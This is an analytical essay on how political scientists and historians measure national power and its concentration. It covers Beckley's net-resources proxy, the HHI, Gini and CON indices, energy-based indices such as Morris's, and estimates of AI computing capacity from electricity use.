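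| | State A | State B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $2.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion | None |
| Cost of subsistence | $0.05 trillion | $0.5 trillion | |
| Surplus domestic product | $1.95 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 30% |
| GDP × GDP per capita (A = 100) | 100 | 10 | 900% |

Both measures count people as a cost, but a 30 percent lead and a tenfold lead imply very different policies. Beckley's costs include more than bare survival, so 30 percent is probably too low. But the proxy gets its tenfold gap by multiplication, without estimating any costs, so the gap would be the same whether B's people lived on $1,000 a year or $3,900.

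### Beckley's evidence

Beckley compared gross and net resources in rivalries where one country had more of the first and its rival had more of the second: Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia, and the United States and the Soviet Union. China lost the First Opium War to Britain, although its economy was far larger than Britain's when the war began in 1839. The Soviet Union scored higher than the United States on CINC during much of the 1970s and 1980s, but by Beckley's estimate the United States had nearly nine times the Soviet Union's net resources. Beckley found that net resources explained what happened in each rivalry better than gross resources did.

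It makes sense to choose cases where the measures disagree, because only those cases can show which measure predicts better. But there are only a few, and they have more than one explanation. Britain was richer per person than China because it had industrialized, and industry also gave it steam-powered warships and better guns. China might have lost even without the burden of feeding a large population. GDP per capita may therefore predict victory because it tracks technology, not because it captures that burden.

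In Beckley's statistical tests of wars and disputes involving great powers over about two hundred years, the proxy predicted outcomes more accurately than gross indicators did. Beckley also substituted it for the original power measures in studies that leading journals had published over the previous five years, and it improved the fit in most of them. This second test measured fit to the same data that produced the estimates, which is an easier standard than the held-back data that Carroll and Kenkel also used. But a formula with two ingredients and no adjustable weights has little capacity to fit chance patterns in the data.

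The reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, an exchange among scholars of international security, broadly accepted the case for counting costs but disagreed about how well Beckley had counted them. Emma Ashford thought Beckley's proxy seemed to perform better than GDP or CINC as a rough measure, but noted that it omits much of what he considers important, including security costs, human capital and investment flows. Two states with the same GDP and population get the same score even if one has peaceful neighbors and the other has to garrison a restless province.

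Ashford also found the fuller comparison of the two countries' accounts uneven. Beckley counted China's domestic security costs against it but left out a separate American fund for war spending, as well as the American National Guard's domestic costs, because state budgets pay for them. He treated natural resources as an asset for the United States but as a sign of dependence on oil and gas for Russia. A proxy that uses only GDP and population at least avoids such judgments.

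Joshua Shifrinson objected to the idea of net resources itself. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for more than forty years despite the ninefold gap, and Germany before the First World War was catching up with Britain although it lagged in net resources. Late industrializers had risen partly by suppressing their people's welfare, which suggests that a government can choose, within limits, how much to spend on its people. As a practical sign of China's rise, Shifrinson noted that the United States had once been comfortable sending an aircraft carrier through the Taiwan Strait but was now looking for ways to defend the region from farther away.

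Beckley replied that the Soviet Union had been a closer rival than China was. The Soviet economy was about 60 percent the size of the American one, as China's was at the time of the exchange, but Soviet income per person was half the American level and China's was a fifth. With these percentages, the proxy gives the United States a lead of 3.3 to 1 over the Soviet Union and 8.3 to 1 over China.

The large gap between the first of these numbers and the ninefold lead that Shifrinson took from the book shows how heavily such scores depend on the underlying estimates. Nobody knows the size of the Soviet economy precisely. If it was 40 percent of the American economy instead of 60, with the same population, the American lead under the proxy rises from 3.3-fold to 7.5-fold. Mauro Gilli, the third reviewer, also cited analysts who thought that China's GDP was overestimated by 10 to 20 percent, which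 would inflate its score by 21 to 44 percent.

### When machines produce most of the output

These errors grow because GDP enters the proxy twice. Multiplying it out gives:

GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

With GDP held constant, every additional person lowers the score. In practice, additional people work and so raise GDP. If a country's population grows by 10 percent and its GDP grows by 6 percent as a result, the score is multiplied by 1.06² / 1.10 = 1.02, and the country is rated slightly stronger. For small changes, the score rises as long as GDP's percentage growth is more than half the population's.

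Automation can push a country below that threshold. If machines do most of the work, 10 percent more people might raise GDP by only 1 percent, which would lower the score by about 7 percent (1.01² / 1.10 = 0.93). If machines do all the work, the extra people add nothing to output and the score falls by 9 percent. A larger population then only lowers the score, and a country that lost half its people without losing any output would double its score.

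Gilli anticipated part of this in the roundtable, suggesting that if automation replaces both manual and intellectual work, China's shrinking workforce could become an asset, while the United States would have to support a growing population that it could not employ. Beckley answered that, at the time, the United States had three to six times China's share of value added in AI, robotics and other advanced industries, and that China depended more on low-skilled mass employment. This answer addresses who would gain from automation, but not whether a measure that scores a country higher for having fewer people would still measure power.

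The formula correctly implies that a smaller population can increase a state's external strength, but it overstates the increase. A state that no longer needs workers or soldiers, but still has to feed and police them, would have more to spend abroad if there were fewer of them. But it would save only what those people had cost. If State B in the earlier example lost half its people and none of its output, its surplus above subsistence would rise from $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, or by 17 percent. The formula would double its score, which the idea of net resources doesn't justify.

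Oil states provide a partial historical comparison, since much of their income depends on few workers. Kuwait was richer per person than Iraq in 1990, but the Iraqi army overran it in about two days. Iraq also had a much larger population and army, and a coalition with strong reasons to protect the region's oil soon drove it out, so the case does not show that Kuwait's wealth was useless. But it suggests that high output per person is a weaker sign of military strength when it comes from wells or machines than when it comes from a skilled population that can also fight.

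For a study of concentration, the formula's larger flaw is that it does not measure who controls the surplus. Spending on schools and pensions leaves a ruler less money for war, but it benefits the recipients, who may have enough political influence to insist on it. If automation removed that influence, a government could cut the spending and keep more for its own purposes. GDP and population might not change, so the score could stay the same even though power had moved from the public to the ruler.

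The formula also does not work for companies. A firm that added $100 billion of value a year with 10,000 employees would score more than twelve times as high as State A, whose economy is twenty times larger, only because the firm has so few people. A company leaves most of the costs of supporting a population to governments.

### What past conflicts can reveal about AI

The Correlates of War Project counts about 95 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007, or about one every two years. Even if every war were an independent test, a measure that picked the right winner in 70 percent of them would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a rival measure's score of 75 percent could be higher only by chance. Wars between great powers are much rarer, and the last full-scale one was between the United States and China in Korea. Disputes are more common, but most are too minor to show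 how a struggle over leadership in AI would end.

The conflicts that did occur are also an unusual sample. A government that expects to lose badly will often give in before a dispute begins, so the weaker states in the data tend to be those with some reason for confidence, such as a powerful ally, difficult terrain or a stronger interest in the outcome. Because the data leave out the cases where power had its clearest effect, power may look less important than it is, and this may explain part of the capability ratio's poor performance. The selection may also distort DOE scores for pairs of states that have never had a dispute, because the model was trained only on pairs that had.

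All these data concern states. They include no contests between companies or between a company and a government, and they do not record whether a ruler became harder to remove. Even a measure that predicted every war correctly would therefore be untested as a measure of power inside a country.

Finally, people did the fighting and most of the work in nearly every conflict researchers have used to train their models. Researchers could add chips or autonomous weapons to such a model, but they would need data from disputes in which states had used them to estimate how much they matter. There are few such disputes, so analysts who want to include AI in a measure of power today have to choose its weight by judgment, as Singer and his colleagues did with soldiers and steel.

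## Turning shares into a measure of concentration

To measure concentration, researchers need a formula that reduces a list of shares, such as the CINC scores of all states, to one number. Several formulas exist, and the same change in shares can raise concentration under one and lower it under another.

Suppose five actors hold 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent of a resource. They could be major powers dividing the world's military capabilities or companies dividing a stock of chips.

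### Large shares and squared shares

The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest few. Economists usually add up the shares of the largest four, eight or twenty firms in an industry. In a group of five, the combined share of the largest two is more informative, and here it is 70 percent. This figure is easy to understand, but it would be the same whether the two held 35 percent each or 60 and 10 percent.

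The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) uses every share. It is the sum of their squares:

HHI = Σ P²

Here P is each actor's share as a fraction. The example gives 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.32. If the resource is a large stock of chips, the HHI is the chance that two chips picked at random have the same owner. It is 1 when one actor holds everything and 1/N when N actors hold equal shares, so its minimum for five actors is 0.20. Squaring gives larger shares more weight, so the leader contributes 0.25 of the 0.32 even though it holds only half the resource.

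Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of actors. *"Effective" Number of Parties* (Laakso and Taagepera, 1979) applied this measure to political parties. In the example it is 1 / 0.32 = 3.1, so the resource is as concentrated as if 3.1 equal actors shared it. A guide from Trinity College Dublin warns against using the effective number as a stand-in for the actual number of parties.

The effective number can also fail to show that one actor has a majority. If the leader takes one percentage point from the second actor, it holds 51 percent and can outvote all the others together, but the effective number falls only from 3.13 to 3.07. *How We Count Counts* explains that Taagepera later proposed also reporting 1 divided by the largest share. That figure falls from 2.00 to 1.96, and any value below 2 means one actor has a majority.

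Conversely, the effective number can change a lot while the leader's share stays the same. If the leader holds 50 percent, the effective number is 2 when a single rival holds the rest and almost 4 when many tiny actors share it. *Constructing the number of parties* warns that users can mistake such mathematical quirks for real changes in competition.

### Why Ray and Singer rejected the Gini coefficient

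The best-known measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It compares the actual distribution with a perfectly equal one. For a short list, the formula is:

Gini = 1 − Σ (2i − 1)P / N

Here i is the actor's rank, with 1 for the largest. The example gives 1 − (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.36.

In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973), Ray and Singer examined whether the Gini coefficient and other existing measures suited the study of major powers. Their main objection to the Gini coefficient was that its upper limit is 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of actors. For the population of a country, that is practically 1, but it is only 0.50 for two actors, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. Because the number of major powers had varied between five and eight, a change in the score could come from a change in this limit.

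The following groups all have a Gini coefficient of 0.50:

| Shares (%) | Gini | HHI | CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 50, 25, 25, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Few people would call these equally concentrated. Dividing the Gini coefficient by its upper limit gives the pair a different score from the two groups of five, but the groups of five still score the same as each other. Ray and Singer tried this correction on their historical data and found that it made the scores less sensitive to differences between years.

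They preferred an index of their own, CON, which is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of actors. This simplifies to:

CON = √[(HHI − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

For the example, CON is √[(0.32 − 0.20) / 0.80] = 0.39. CON is 0 when shares are equal and 1 when one actor holds everything, however many actors there are. Taagepera and Ray (1977), in *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, interpret the values in between by finding the split between two actors that has the same CON. The larger actor in that split holds (1 + CON) / 2 of the total, so 0.39 corresponds to a split of about 69 to 31.

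They also showed that squaring the shares in CON is a choice. Raising the shares to a higher power generally produces higher scores, while a power close to 1 produces a measure based on entropy, which depends less on the largest actor. The example scores only 0.16 on that measure. A concentration score therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

### Adding an actor with nothing

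Suppose a sixth actor joins the list and holds none of the resource. The share of the largest two, the HHI and the effective number all stay the same, but CON rises from 0.39 to 0.43 and the Gini coefficient from 0.36 to 0.47.

Ray and Singer wanted CON to rise in such cases. They imagined a group of three countries in which one owns 90 percent of the military aircraft. If two more countries join and the leader keeps its 90 percent, one country in five holds that share instead of one in three. But they accepted that an economist could see an industry as less concentrated after the same change, because two new firms have entered a market that three used to share.

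The HHI and CON can disagree substantially. If ten newcomers with shares of 0.1 percent each join five equal actors, the HHI falls slightly, from 0.200 to 0.196, because there are more competitors. By the formula above, CON rises from 0 to 0.37, because the original five now have much larger shares than the newcomers.

CON is the better choice for a group with a meaningful membership, such as the states of a region, where a share of zero reflects a member's real position. The HHI is safer when the list has no natural end, because with CON an analyst could raise the measured concentration of AI chips just by adding start-ups that own none.

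### What concentration has to do with war

Ray and Singer devised CON for research on whether equality among the major powers makes war less or more likely. Balance of power theorists argue that equality deters potential attackers, who can expect to face an equally strong coalition. Theorists of preponderance argue that peace depends on a dominant state that no other state dares to challenge.

In their 1972 study, Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found support for each theory in a different century. Higher concentration went with more war among the major powers in the nineteenth century and with less war in the twentieth. The evidence for this contrast was thin, because measuring every five years from 1820 to 1965 gives about thirty data points, which they had to divide between the two centuries.

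Wayman used their data in *Bipolarity and War* to study the size of wars separately from their frequency. The two strongest powers held more than half of the major powers' capabilities about two-thirds of the time. Wars were about as frequent in those periods as in the others, but three-quarters of them were small. When capabilities were more dispersed, three-quarters of the wars were large, including both world wars. The relationship between concentration and war size weakened when Wayman changed the cutoff for either one.

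Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, proposed that both theories were partly right. War was most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration, so a graph of the relationship looks like an upside-down U. Plauché (2005), in *Democratic Peace*, summarizes the reasoning. As capabilities become less equal, fewer combinations of states are strong enough to block an aggressor, but once one state is far ahead, the others tend to give in without a fight. Two periods could therefore show opposite results if one lay mostly on the rising side of the curve and the other mostly on the falling side.

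Mansfield also split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them. The HHI makes this split easy to see, because it can be rewritten as:

HHI = (1 + V²) / N

V is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the average share, so it measures inequality alone. In the example, V² is 0.6 and the HHI is (0.6 + 1) / 5 = 0.32. Three equal powers have almost the same HHI, 0.33, with no inequality. Mansfield found that both components influenced war and that the effect of each depended on the level of the other. An analyst who reports only the combined score would miss this interaction.

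The curve also covers a narrow range. The Pardee Center's *IP Equations*, which documents a forecasting model that draws on this research, reports that Mansfield considered the analysis valid only for concentration scores between 0.202 and 0.417. The five-actor example scores 0.39, which is within that range, but adding a powerless sixth actor raises the score to 0.43, which is above it. If AI pushed the concentration of national capabilities well above its historical level, the curve could not show whether war would become more or less likely.

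By 2010, one book had called CON the most potent predictor of conflict between states. Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, disagreed after reviewing almost four decades of research. They judged many of the theoretical arguments linking CON to conflict implausible or illogical and found the statistical results inconsistent, but they did not blame the index. Ray had helped invent it and so had some reason to defend it, but the conclusion is plausible, since a formula can summarize shares correctly without explaining why they should lead to war. The research therefore gives no threshold above which a concentration score signals danger.

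### Who is on the list

Anyone calculating these scores first has to decide which actors to list and which to treat as one. Taagepera and Ray asked whether Austria was a nonexistent state or a state with zero power between 1939 and 1944, when it was part of Germany. Someone studying the car industry has to decide whether to include workshops that build five specialty cars a year.

Studies of the major powers leave out most small states, so their concentration scores can depend on where they set the cutoff. The Pardee Center's model normally counts a state as a great power if it has at least 5 percent of world power. In its forecasts, Japan falls below that line fairly early, and the concentration score jumps because one fewer state is counted. The center therefore also calculates a version in which great-power status fades gradually. Other versions treat the European Union as a single power,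 which changes the score without any change in what its members own.

CON also depends on which countries analysts count as one system. Taagepera and Ray imagined two isolated continents, each with one country that holds all the power. If each continent has five countries, CON is 1 on both. Once the continents make contact and analysts treat them as one system, CON falls to 0.67, although no country has gained or lost anything. The Gini coefficient stays at 0.80. Power has become less concentrated if the two dominant countries now check each other, but not if they still rule their own continents undisturbed.

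Alliances can shorten the list. This is what happens to the example when actors combine:

| Who acts together | Shares (%) | HHI | Effective number | CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| The leader and the second actor | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| The three smallest | 50, 30, 20 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| Everyone except the leader | 50, 50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

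Any combination of actors raises the HHI, because fewer independent actors remain. CON falls when the weaker actors unite, because the remaining actors are more evenly matched. When everyone unites against the leader, CON drops to zero and the HHI rises to 0.50. The alliance checks the leader's power, but people outside both camps now face two decision-makers who control everything.

Historical alliances did not simply follow the distribution of capabilities. Wayman treated major powers as one bloc if each had a defense pact with all the others, as France, Britain and the United States did in 1955. He then divided the number of blocs and unattached powers by the total number of major powers. Between 1815 and 1965, this ratio had a correlation of only 0.12 with CON. For example, capabilities were unusually dispersed around 1900, yet by the eve of the First World War the powers had gathered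 into blocs, which a list of separate states would not have shown.

The number of blocs depends on how they are counted. Bueno de Mesquita, another political scientist, counted clusters among all states, not just the major powers. For 1960, his method gave a cluster of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO. By his count, the 1950s were among the decades with the most blocs, while by Wayman's they had the fewest since the Napoleonic Wars.

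Ownership and dependence are harder to handle because they are often partial. Suppose the five actors are companies and the leader buys 40 percent of the second-largest. Whether the two still make decisions independently depends on voting rights, board seats and contracts, none of which are reflected in the HHI. An analyst can calculate the HHI both ways, getting 0.32 if the two companies are separate and 0.52 if the leader controls the other. A conclusion that holds at only one of these values depends on a judgment about control.

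Dependence can also give influence to an actor that holds none of the resource. Suppose all five companies rely on one supplier for repairs, and the supplier can refuse to serve any of them. Adding the supplier to the list with a share of zero leaves the HHI at 0.32. CON rises to 0.43, but it would rise by the same amount if we instead added a company with a zero share that nobody depended on.

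## Energy as a measure of power

Kitchen objected that CINC adds soldiers to steel, though the two have no common unit. Energy might provide one, since soldiers eat, steelworks burn coal, and cities need food and fuel from elsewhere. CINC already includes energy consumption, but some anthropologists and sociologists have treated energy as the basis of everything a society can do. If they are right, an analyst could follow shifts in power by tracking energy use, including the electricity that AI uses.

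### Energy, surplus and control

In *Modern Capitalist Culture*, the anthropologist Leslie White argued that a society's cultural development is directly proportional to the energy it harnesses per person per year, other things being equal. He used "culture" to mean everything from tools to political institutions. For most of human history, muscles supplied nearly all the energy, so development was slow. Farming and domestic animals increased the supply, and cities and empires followed. Coal and the steam engine increased it again, and in White's account this raised western Europe, and later the United States, above the rest of the world.

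White had stated a version of this law in 1943. *Historical trends in global energy consumption* (2010) summarizes it as saying that development depends on the energy harnessed per person, the efficiency with which people extract useful work from it, or both. White's own history describes one gain in efficiency, a new type of harness that reached western Europe in about the tenth century and increased a horse's work output by about 300 percent. A count of the energy in the horse's feed would have missed this gain. Even so, in a 1949 passage quoted in Freitas's *Xenology* (1979), White regarded energy as primary and tools as secondary.

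In *Energía y sociedad (selección)*, excerpts from a 1955 book, the sociologist Fred Cottrell added the idea of surplus energy, the energy people have left after subtracting what they spent to get it. A traveler who eats cherries growing beside the road gains a surplus, while a hunter who crosses thirty hectares to catch one hare probably uses more energy than the meat provides. Surplus energy resembles Beckley's net resources but is measured in physical units. If a country burned half its oil to extract the other half, its total output would greatly overstate its power.

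Cottrell held that the available energy limits what people can do and influences what they will do, but that their values and choices also matter. This claim is weaker than White's and easier to defend, because societies with similar energy supplies can develop very differently. *Culture and Energy Usage*, a survey of these theories, notes that Ireland and New Zealand used very similar amounts of fossil fuel per person in the 1970s, although people often cited Ireland as an example of stagnation and New Zealand as one of smooth progress.

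Neither energy per person nor surplus energy shows who benefits. White wrote that farming, which raised energy per person, also left a small class with a near-monopoly of political power. Richard Adams, an anthropologist who built on White's work, defined power as the control one actor has over energy flows that form part of another actor's environment, as summarized by Eric Wolf (1990).

According to *Culture and Energy Usage*, for example, the owners of the American railroads dominated political life while large-scale transport depended on them, and lost much of that power once trucks, cars and public roads offered an alternative. This did not require Americans to use less energy. Adams's definition is the closest of the three to Dahl's, because it describes a relation between actors. It is also the hardest to apply, because an analyst has to find out who could cut off whom and how the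 other side would respond.

### An index covering 16,000 years

The historian Ian Morris built the most ambitious index based on energy in *Social Development* (2010), and later wrote a book about it, *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). He wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world, and thought scholars disagreed partly because they had never measured what they were trying to explain. The index measures social development, meaning a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. His fuller definition includes the ability to extend power at the expense of other communities and to defend against their attempts to do the same.

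Morris first chose the most developed "core" of the East and of the West to compare at each date, going back to 14,000 BCE. The Western core moved from southwest Asia and Egypt to the Mediterranean, then to northwestern Europe and finally to the United States. The Eastern core was in China's Yellow and Yangzi river valleys for most of the period. It was Japan in 1900, and Japan and eastern China in 2000.

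He then estimated four traits for each core:

- Energy capture is all the energy people obtain as food, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day.
- Organization is the population of the largest city, which serves as a proxy for the ability to coordinate large numbers of people.
- War-making capacity is a judgment based on the size of armies, their technology and their effectiveness in battle.
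- Information technology combines literacy with the means of storing and sending information.

To convert these into points, Morris gave 250 points on each trait to whichever core ranked higher in 2000. Every other score is in proportion:

Points = 250 × (amount / highest amount in 2000)

Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, which earned the West 250 points for energy. The Western core captured about 92,000 in 1900, so it scored 250 × 92,000 / 230,000 = 100 points. Neither the West nor the East reached the maximum total of 1,000 points for 2000. The East had the largest city, Tokyo, and so received the full 250 points for organization, while the West received 156. The East received only 12.5 points for war-making.

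| Year | West, energy | West, total | East, energy | East, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 42 |
| 1500 | 29 | 33 | 33 | 39 |
| 1800 | 41 | 51 | 39 | 50 |
| 1900 | 100 | 170 | 53 | 71 |
| 2000 | 250 | 906 | 113 | 565 |

By these scores, the West led for most of the time since the last Ice Age, the East overtook it in 541, and the West regained the lead in 1773.

### How the year 2000 shapes the earlier scores

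The four traits have equal weight only in 2000. Morris estimates that over the twentieth century the size of the largest city quadrupled, war-making capacity increased fiftyfold and information technology about eightyfold, while energy capture per person little more than doubled. Because he scored everything relative to 2000, the traits that grew fastest have almost no influence on earlier totals. In 1800, the West scores 0.5 out of 250 for war-making. Energy makes up 82 percent of the Western total that year, compared with 28 percent in 2000. The anthropologist Thomas Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, found that energy generally contributes 75 percent or more of the total.

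A different ceiling would produce a different history. Suppose the index had ended in 1900 and given 250 points on each trait to that year's leader, which was the West in all four. With Morris's estimates otherwise unchanged, the totals for 1700 and 1800 would be:

| | Ceiling in 2000 | Ceiling in 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| West, 1700 | 41 | 138 |
| East, 1700 | 42 | 129 |
| West, 1800 | 51 | 185 |
| East, 1800 | 50 | 156 |

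(The Eastern total for 1700 is the sum of the four traits. Morris's own table gives 45, which does not match them.)

With the ceiling set at 1900 levels, the West is already ahead in 1700, and its lead in 1800 grows from 2 percent to 19 percent. Western advantages in weapons and information count for more because they are no longer scored against the much higher levels reached in the twentieth century. The date at which one side overtook the other therefore depends partly on the year chosen for the ceiling. The same would happen in an index that scored compute relative to its 2026 level. Compute has grown so fast that its scores for 2016 would be close to zero, so the other components would determine who appeared to lead that year.

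Morris tried using energy capture alone and got a similar long-run picture, with the East ahead between about 550 and 1750. He rejected this version because, since the industrial revolution, small increases in total energy have accompanied huge gains in particular fields. Energy is therefore a reasonable summary of his index until about 1800 and a poor one afterward. Currie reports that Morris also took logarithms of the scores before adding them, which reduces the dominance of energy, and that the broad pattern remained. This result supports the long-run pattern but gives less support to any single date.

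### Guesswork, averages and waste

Statistics on energy use are reliable only from the early nineteenth century in the West and from partway through the twentieth in the East. For earlier dates, Morris started from a 1971 diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook, who estimated typical energy use at six stages of development without giving sources. Morris then adjusted the estimates using evidence such as crops, wages and the remains of houses. By his estimates, Western energy capture rose from 12,000 kilocalories in 3000 BCE to 31,000 three thousand years later, whereas White saw little advance between about 2800 BCE and the beginning of the Christian era.

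Morris accepts that the scores contain mistakes and asks how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. If he had underestimated every Western score by 10 percent and overestimated every Eastern one by 10 percent, or the reverse, the main pattern would hold. With errors of 20 percent, it would disappear. Depending on the direction of the errors, either the West would always have led or the East would have led 90 percent of the time. He rejects errors that large because they imply absurd results, such as imperial Rome scoring only five points below industrial Japan in 1900.

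Currie points out that because the scales are arbitrary and the sources so varied, it is hard to know whether 10 or 20 percent is the right margin to test. He finds more reassurance in the populations of the largest cities, which scholars can estimate better and which show much the same pattern. But the test concerns the overall pattern over 16,000 years. The two totals for 1800 differ by less than 2 percent, so an error well within Morris's own margin could reverse their order.

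Averages raise a different problem, because energy per person does not show how much energy any country, group or person controls. A country of 10 million people who each capture 200,000 kilocalories a day scores four times as high as a country of 1 billion who each capture 50,000, although the second country has 25 times as much energy in total. The second country's score would also stay the same if one family controlled half of its fuel.

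The cores often do not match any single actor. In 1900 the Western core consisted of Germany, France, Britain and the United States, which were at war with one another less than twenty years later. Currie also notes that the Western core in 1500 is western Europe, but its organization score is based on the city of Cairo. Morris answers the complaint that numbers dehumanize people by arguing that why the West rules is a comparative, quantitative question, and he adds that a high score implies nothing about moral worth. This is a fair defense of the index for its own purpose, but it does not address who inside a society controls the energy.

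Measuring power by energy capture can also count wasted energy as power. Producing one calorie of meat takes about ten calories of feed, so a society that switches from grain to meat raises its score without eating any more. Cottrell found a clearer case in a study of maize farming in the Mexican village of Tepoztlán. Farming a hectare with a hoe took about 165 days of human labor, which he estimated at 165 horsepower-hours. With an ox-drawn plow, it took 50 days of human labor and about 30 days' work by a pair of oxen, totaling 500 horsepower-hours. Plow farming used three times as much energy, yet hoe farming yielded as much per hectare as the best plow farming and often twice as much as average plow farming. The plow gave villagers 115 days of free time per hectare, which may be valuable, but an energy total does not measure it.

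The other three traits in Morris's index partly correct for waste, since they measure some of what a society achieves with its energy. But before 1900, the choice of ceiling gives them too little influence to correct much.

### Useful work

One way to remove some of the waste is to measure useful work, the energy that remains as motion, heat or light after conversion losses:

Useful work = energy used × conversion efficiency

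Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, estimates that the world converted no more than 20 percent of its energy into useful forms in 1900, more than 35 percent by 1950 and 50 percent of its commercial energy by 2015. At these average efficiencies, a country that used the same amount of energy in 1900 and 2015 would have obtained about 2.5 times as much useful work in 2015. Ayres and Warr calculated useful work for the United States and Japan from 1900 to 2004, so well-documented economies can be compared on this measure.

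Correcting for efficiency changes the figures too little to make energy a good general measure of power. Western energy capture per person rose about 2.5-fold over the twentieth century. Multiplying that by a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency gives roughly a sixfold rise in useful work per person, while Morris estimates a fiftyfold rise in war-making capacity. Most of the remaining increase must have come from what people did with the work, such as designing better weapons. Useful work also includes heat that a radiator delivers to a room, even if the heat then escapes through a thin wall.

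Energy use alone does not measure how much useful work a computer does, because a chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat whether it is used to design a drug or multiply random numbers. To estimate AI capacity from electricity use, an analyst needs to know how many operations the chip performs per unit of energy.

### Electricity and AI capacity

Data centers used around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, and AI was only one of their workloads. National energy totals are therefore almost useless for tracking AI. Even if data centers used 1.5 percent of all energy, not just electricity, a country that owned all of them would gain only 0.015 / 6 = 0.0025 on its CINC score.

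Figures for individual sites and regions are more informative. The IEA reports that a conventional data center draws about 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large one built for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. Data centers consume about 20 percent of the metered electricity in Ireland and 25 percent of the supply in Virginia.

The largest sites need several hundred megawatts. Amazon built a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that it would have a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by early January 2026. The paper counts 1.5 of these chips as one H100-equivalent, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. If the Trainium2 is about as efficient as the H100, a million of them draw around 470 megawatts, not counting cooling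 and other equipment.

That calculation depends on an assumption about efficiency, which varies widely between chips. Nvidia rates its A100 chip, released in 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second with a maximum draw of 400 watts, and the H100, released in 2022, at about 989 trillion with 700 watts. The A100 therefore performs 0.78 trillion operations per joule of energy and the H100 performs 1.41 trillion. If a site has 100 megawatts for its chips alone, the difference is as follows:

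| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the site can run | 250,000 | 143,000 |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 79,000 | 143,000 |

The site with H100s has far fewer chips but 81 percent more capacity. An owner who replaced all the A100s with H100s would gain this much for the same electricity bill.

The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose country A runs 600 megawatts of H100s, while country B, limited to A100s by export controls, runs 1,000 megawatts of those. A has about 857,000 H100-equivalents and B about 789,000. B uses two-thirds more electricity than A but has 8 percent less computing capacity.

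China's computing capacity is harder to estimate from electricity use. You et al. put Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese chip, at 780 to 800 trillion operations per second, about four-fifths of the H100's rating. Equal electricity use would mean equal capacity only if the 910C drew about a fifth less power than an H100. Published ratings for the older 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion, a 43 percent difference from lowest to highest. An analyst who knew exactly how much power a Chinese data center used could still misjudge its computing capacity by a wide margin.

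### Checking claims about compute

Electricity data are more useful for ruling out claims about computing capacity than for estimating it. A site's running capacity cannot exceed its power supply multiplied by the efficiency of the best available chips. If a company claimed to be running a million H100s on a 100-megawatt connection, each chip would get 100 watts, a seventh of its maximum draw and too little to run near full speed. Analysts can make this check without the company's cooperation if the size of the grid connection is public. The check becomes unreliable when a site generates its own power, unless analysts can estimate that too.

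Electricity use can also distinguish chips that are running from chips that someone has only bought. You and colleagues caution that buyers take time to install chips after acquiring them, so sales figures overstate working capacity. A company that has chips but no power for them cannot yet use them.

Power supply is one of the limits on how quickly countries can build data centers. According to the IEA, emerging and developing economies other than China have over two-thirds of the world's people, less than a third of its electricity generation and less than 10 percent of its data-center capacity. Because their share of data centers is smaller than their share of electricity, more power stations alone would not close the gap. Where outages are frequent, operators also need costly backup systems, which makes renting computing abroad more attractive.

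High electricity use is weak evidence of high AI capacity, because a site may be running older chips or storing videos. Better software can also get more from the same number of operations without changing electricity use. Where the electricity is used also doesn't establish who has power in Adams's sense. Ireland's 20 percent would suggest that it is a leading AI nation, but American companies own many of the data centers there and decide what they run. The Irish authorities could restrict the electricity supply, and the companies could move some of the work elsewhere in response. How much control each has over the other depends on how quickly the companies could move and what it would cost them.

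## Measuring what a state can get done

Before the 1967 war, Egypt's economy was about one and a half times as large as Israel's, and a score calculated in the same way as CINC put Egypt ahead by 73 to 27, but Israel won in six days. In *Estimating Outcomes and Consequences of Interstate Wars*, a report to the American Defense Department's research agency, Organski and Kugler (1977) argued that analysts made such misjudgments because they had counted what each society possessed, but not how much of it the government could collect and use.

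Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions "state capacity". AI could raise it without changing a country's share of the world's steel, energy or chips, for example by making tax evasion easier to detect.

### Taxes collected and taxes expected

Organski and Kugler thought a capable government had to reach most of its people and extract resources from them. They gave up on measuring reach because voter turnout, the most accessible evidence, was misleading. In some countries, officials took villagers to the polls every four or five years but otherwise had little influence on their lives. Taxes looked like better evidence of extraction, since people avoid paying them if they can.

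The ratio of taxes to national output would flatter oil states, which live on royalties and barely need to tax their people. It would also be unfair to governments of poor farming countries, where families eat most of what they grow. Organski and Kugler therefore used data from 38 mostly developing countries between 1950 and 1974 to predict how much a government would normally collect, given the structure of its economy. They then compared this with what it did collect:

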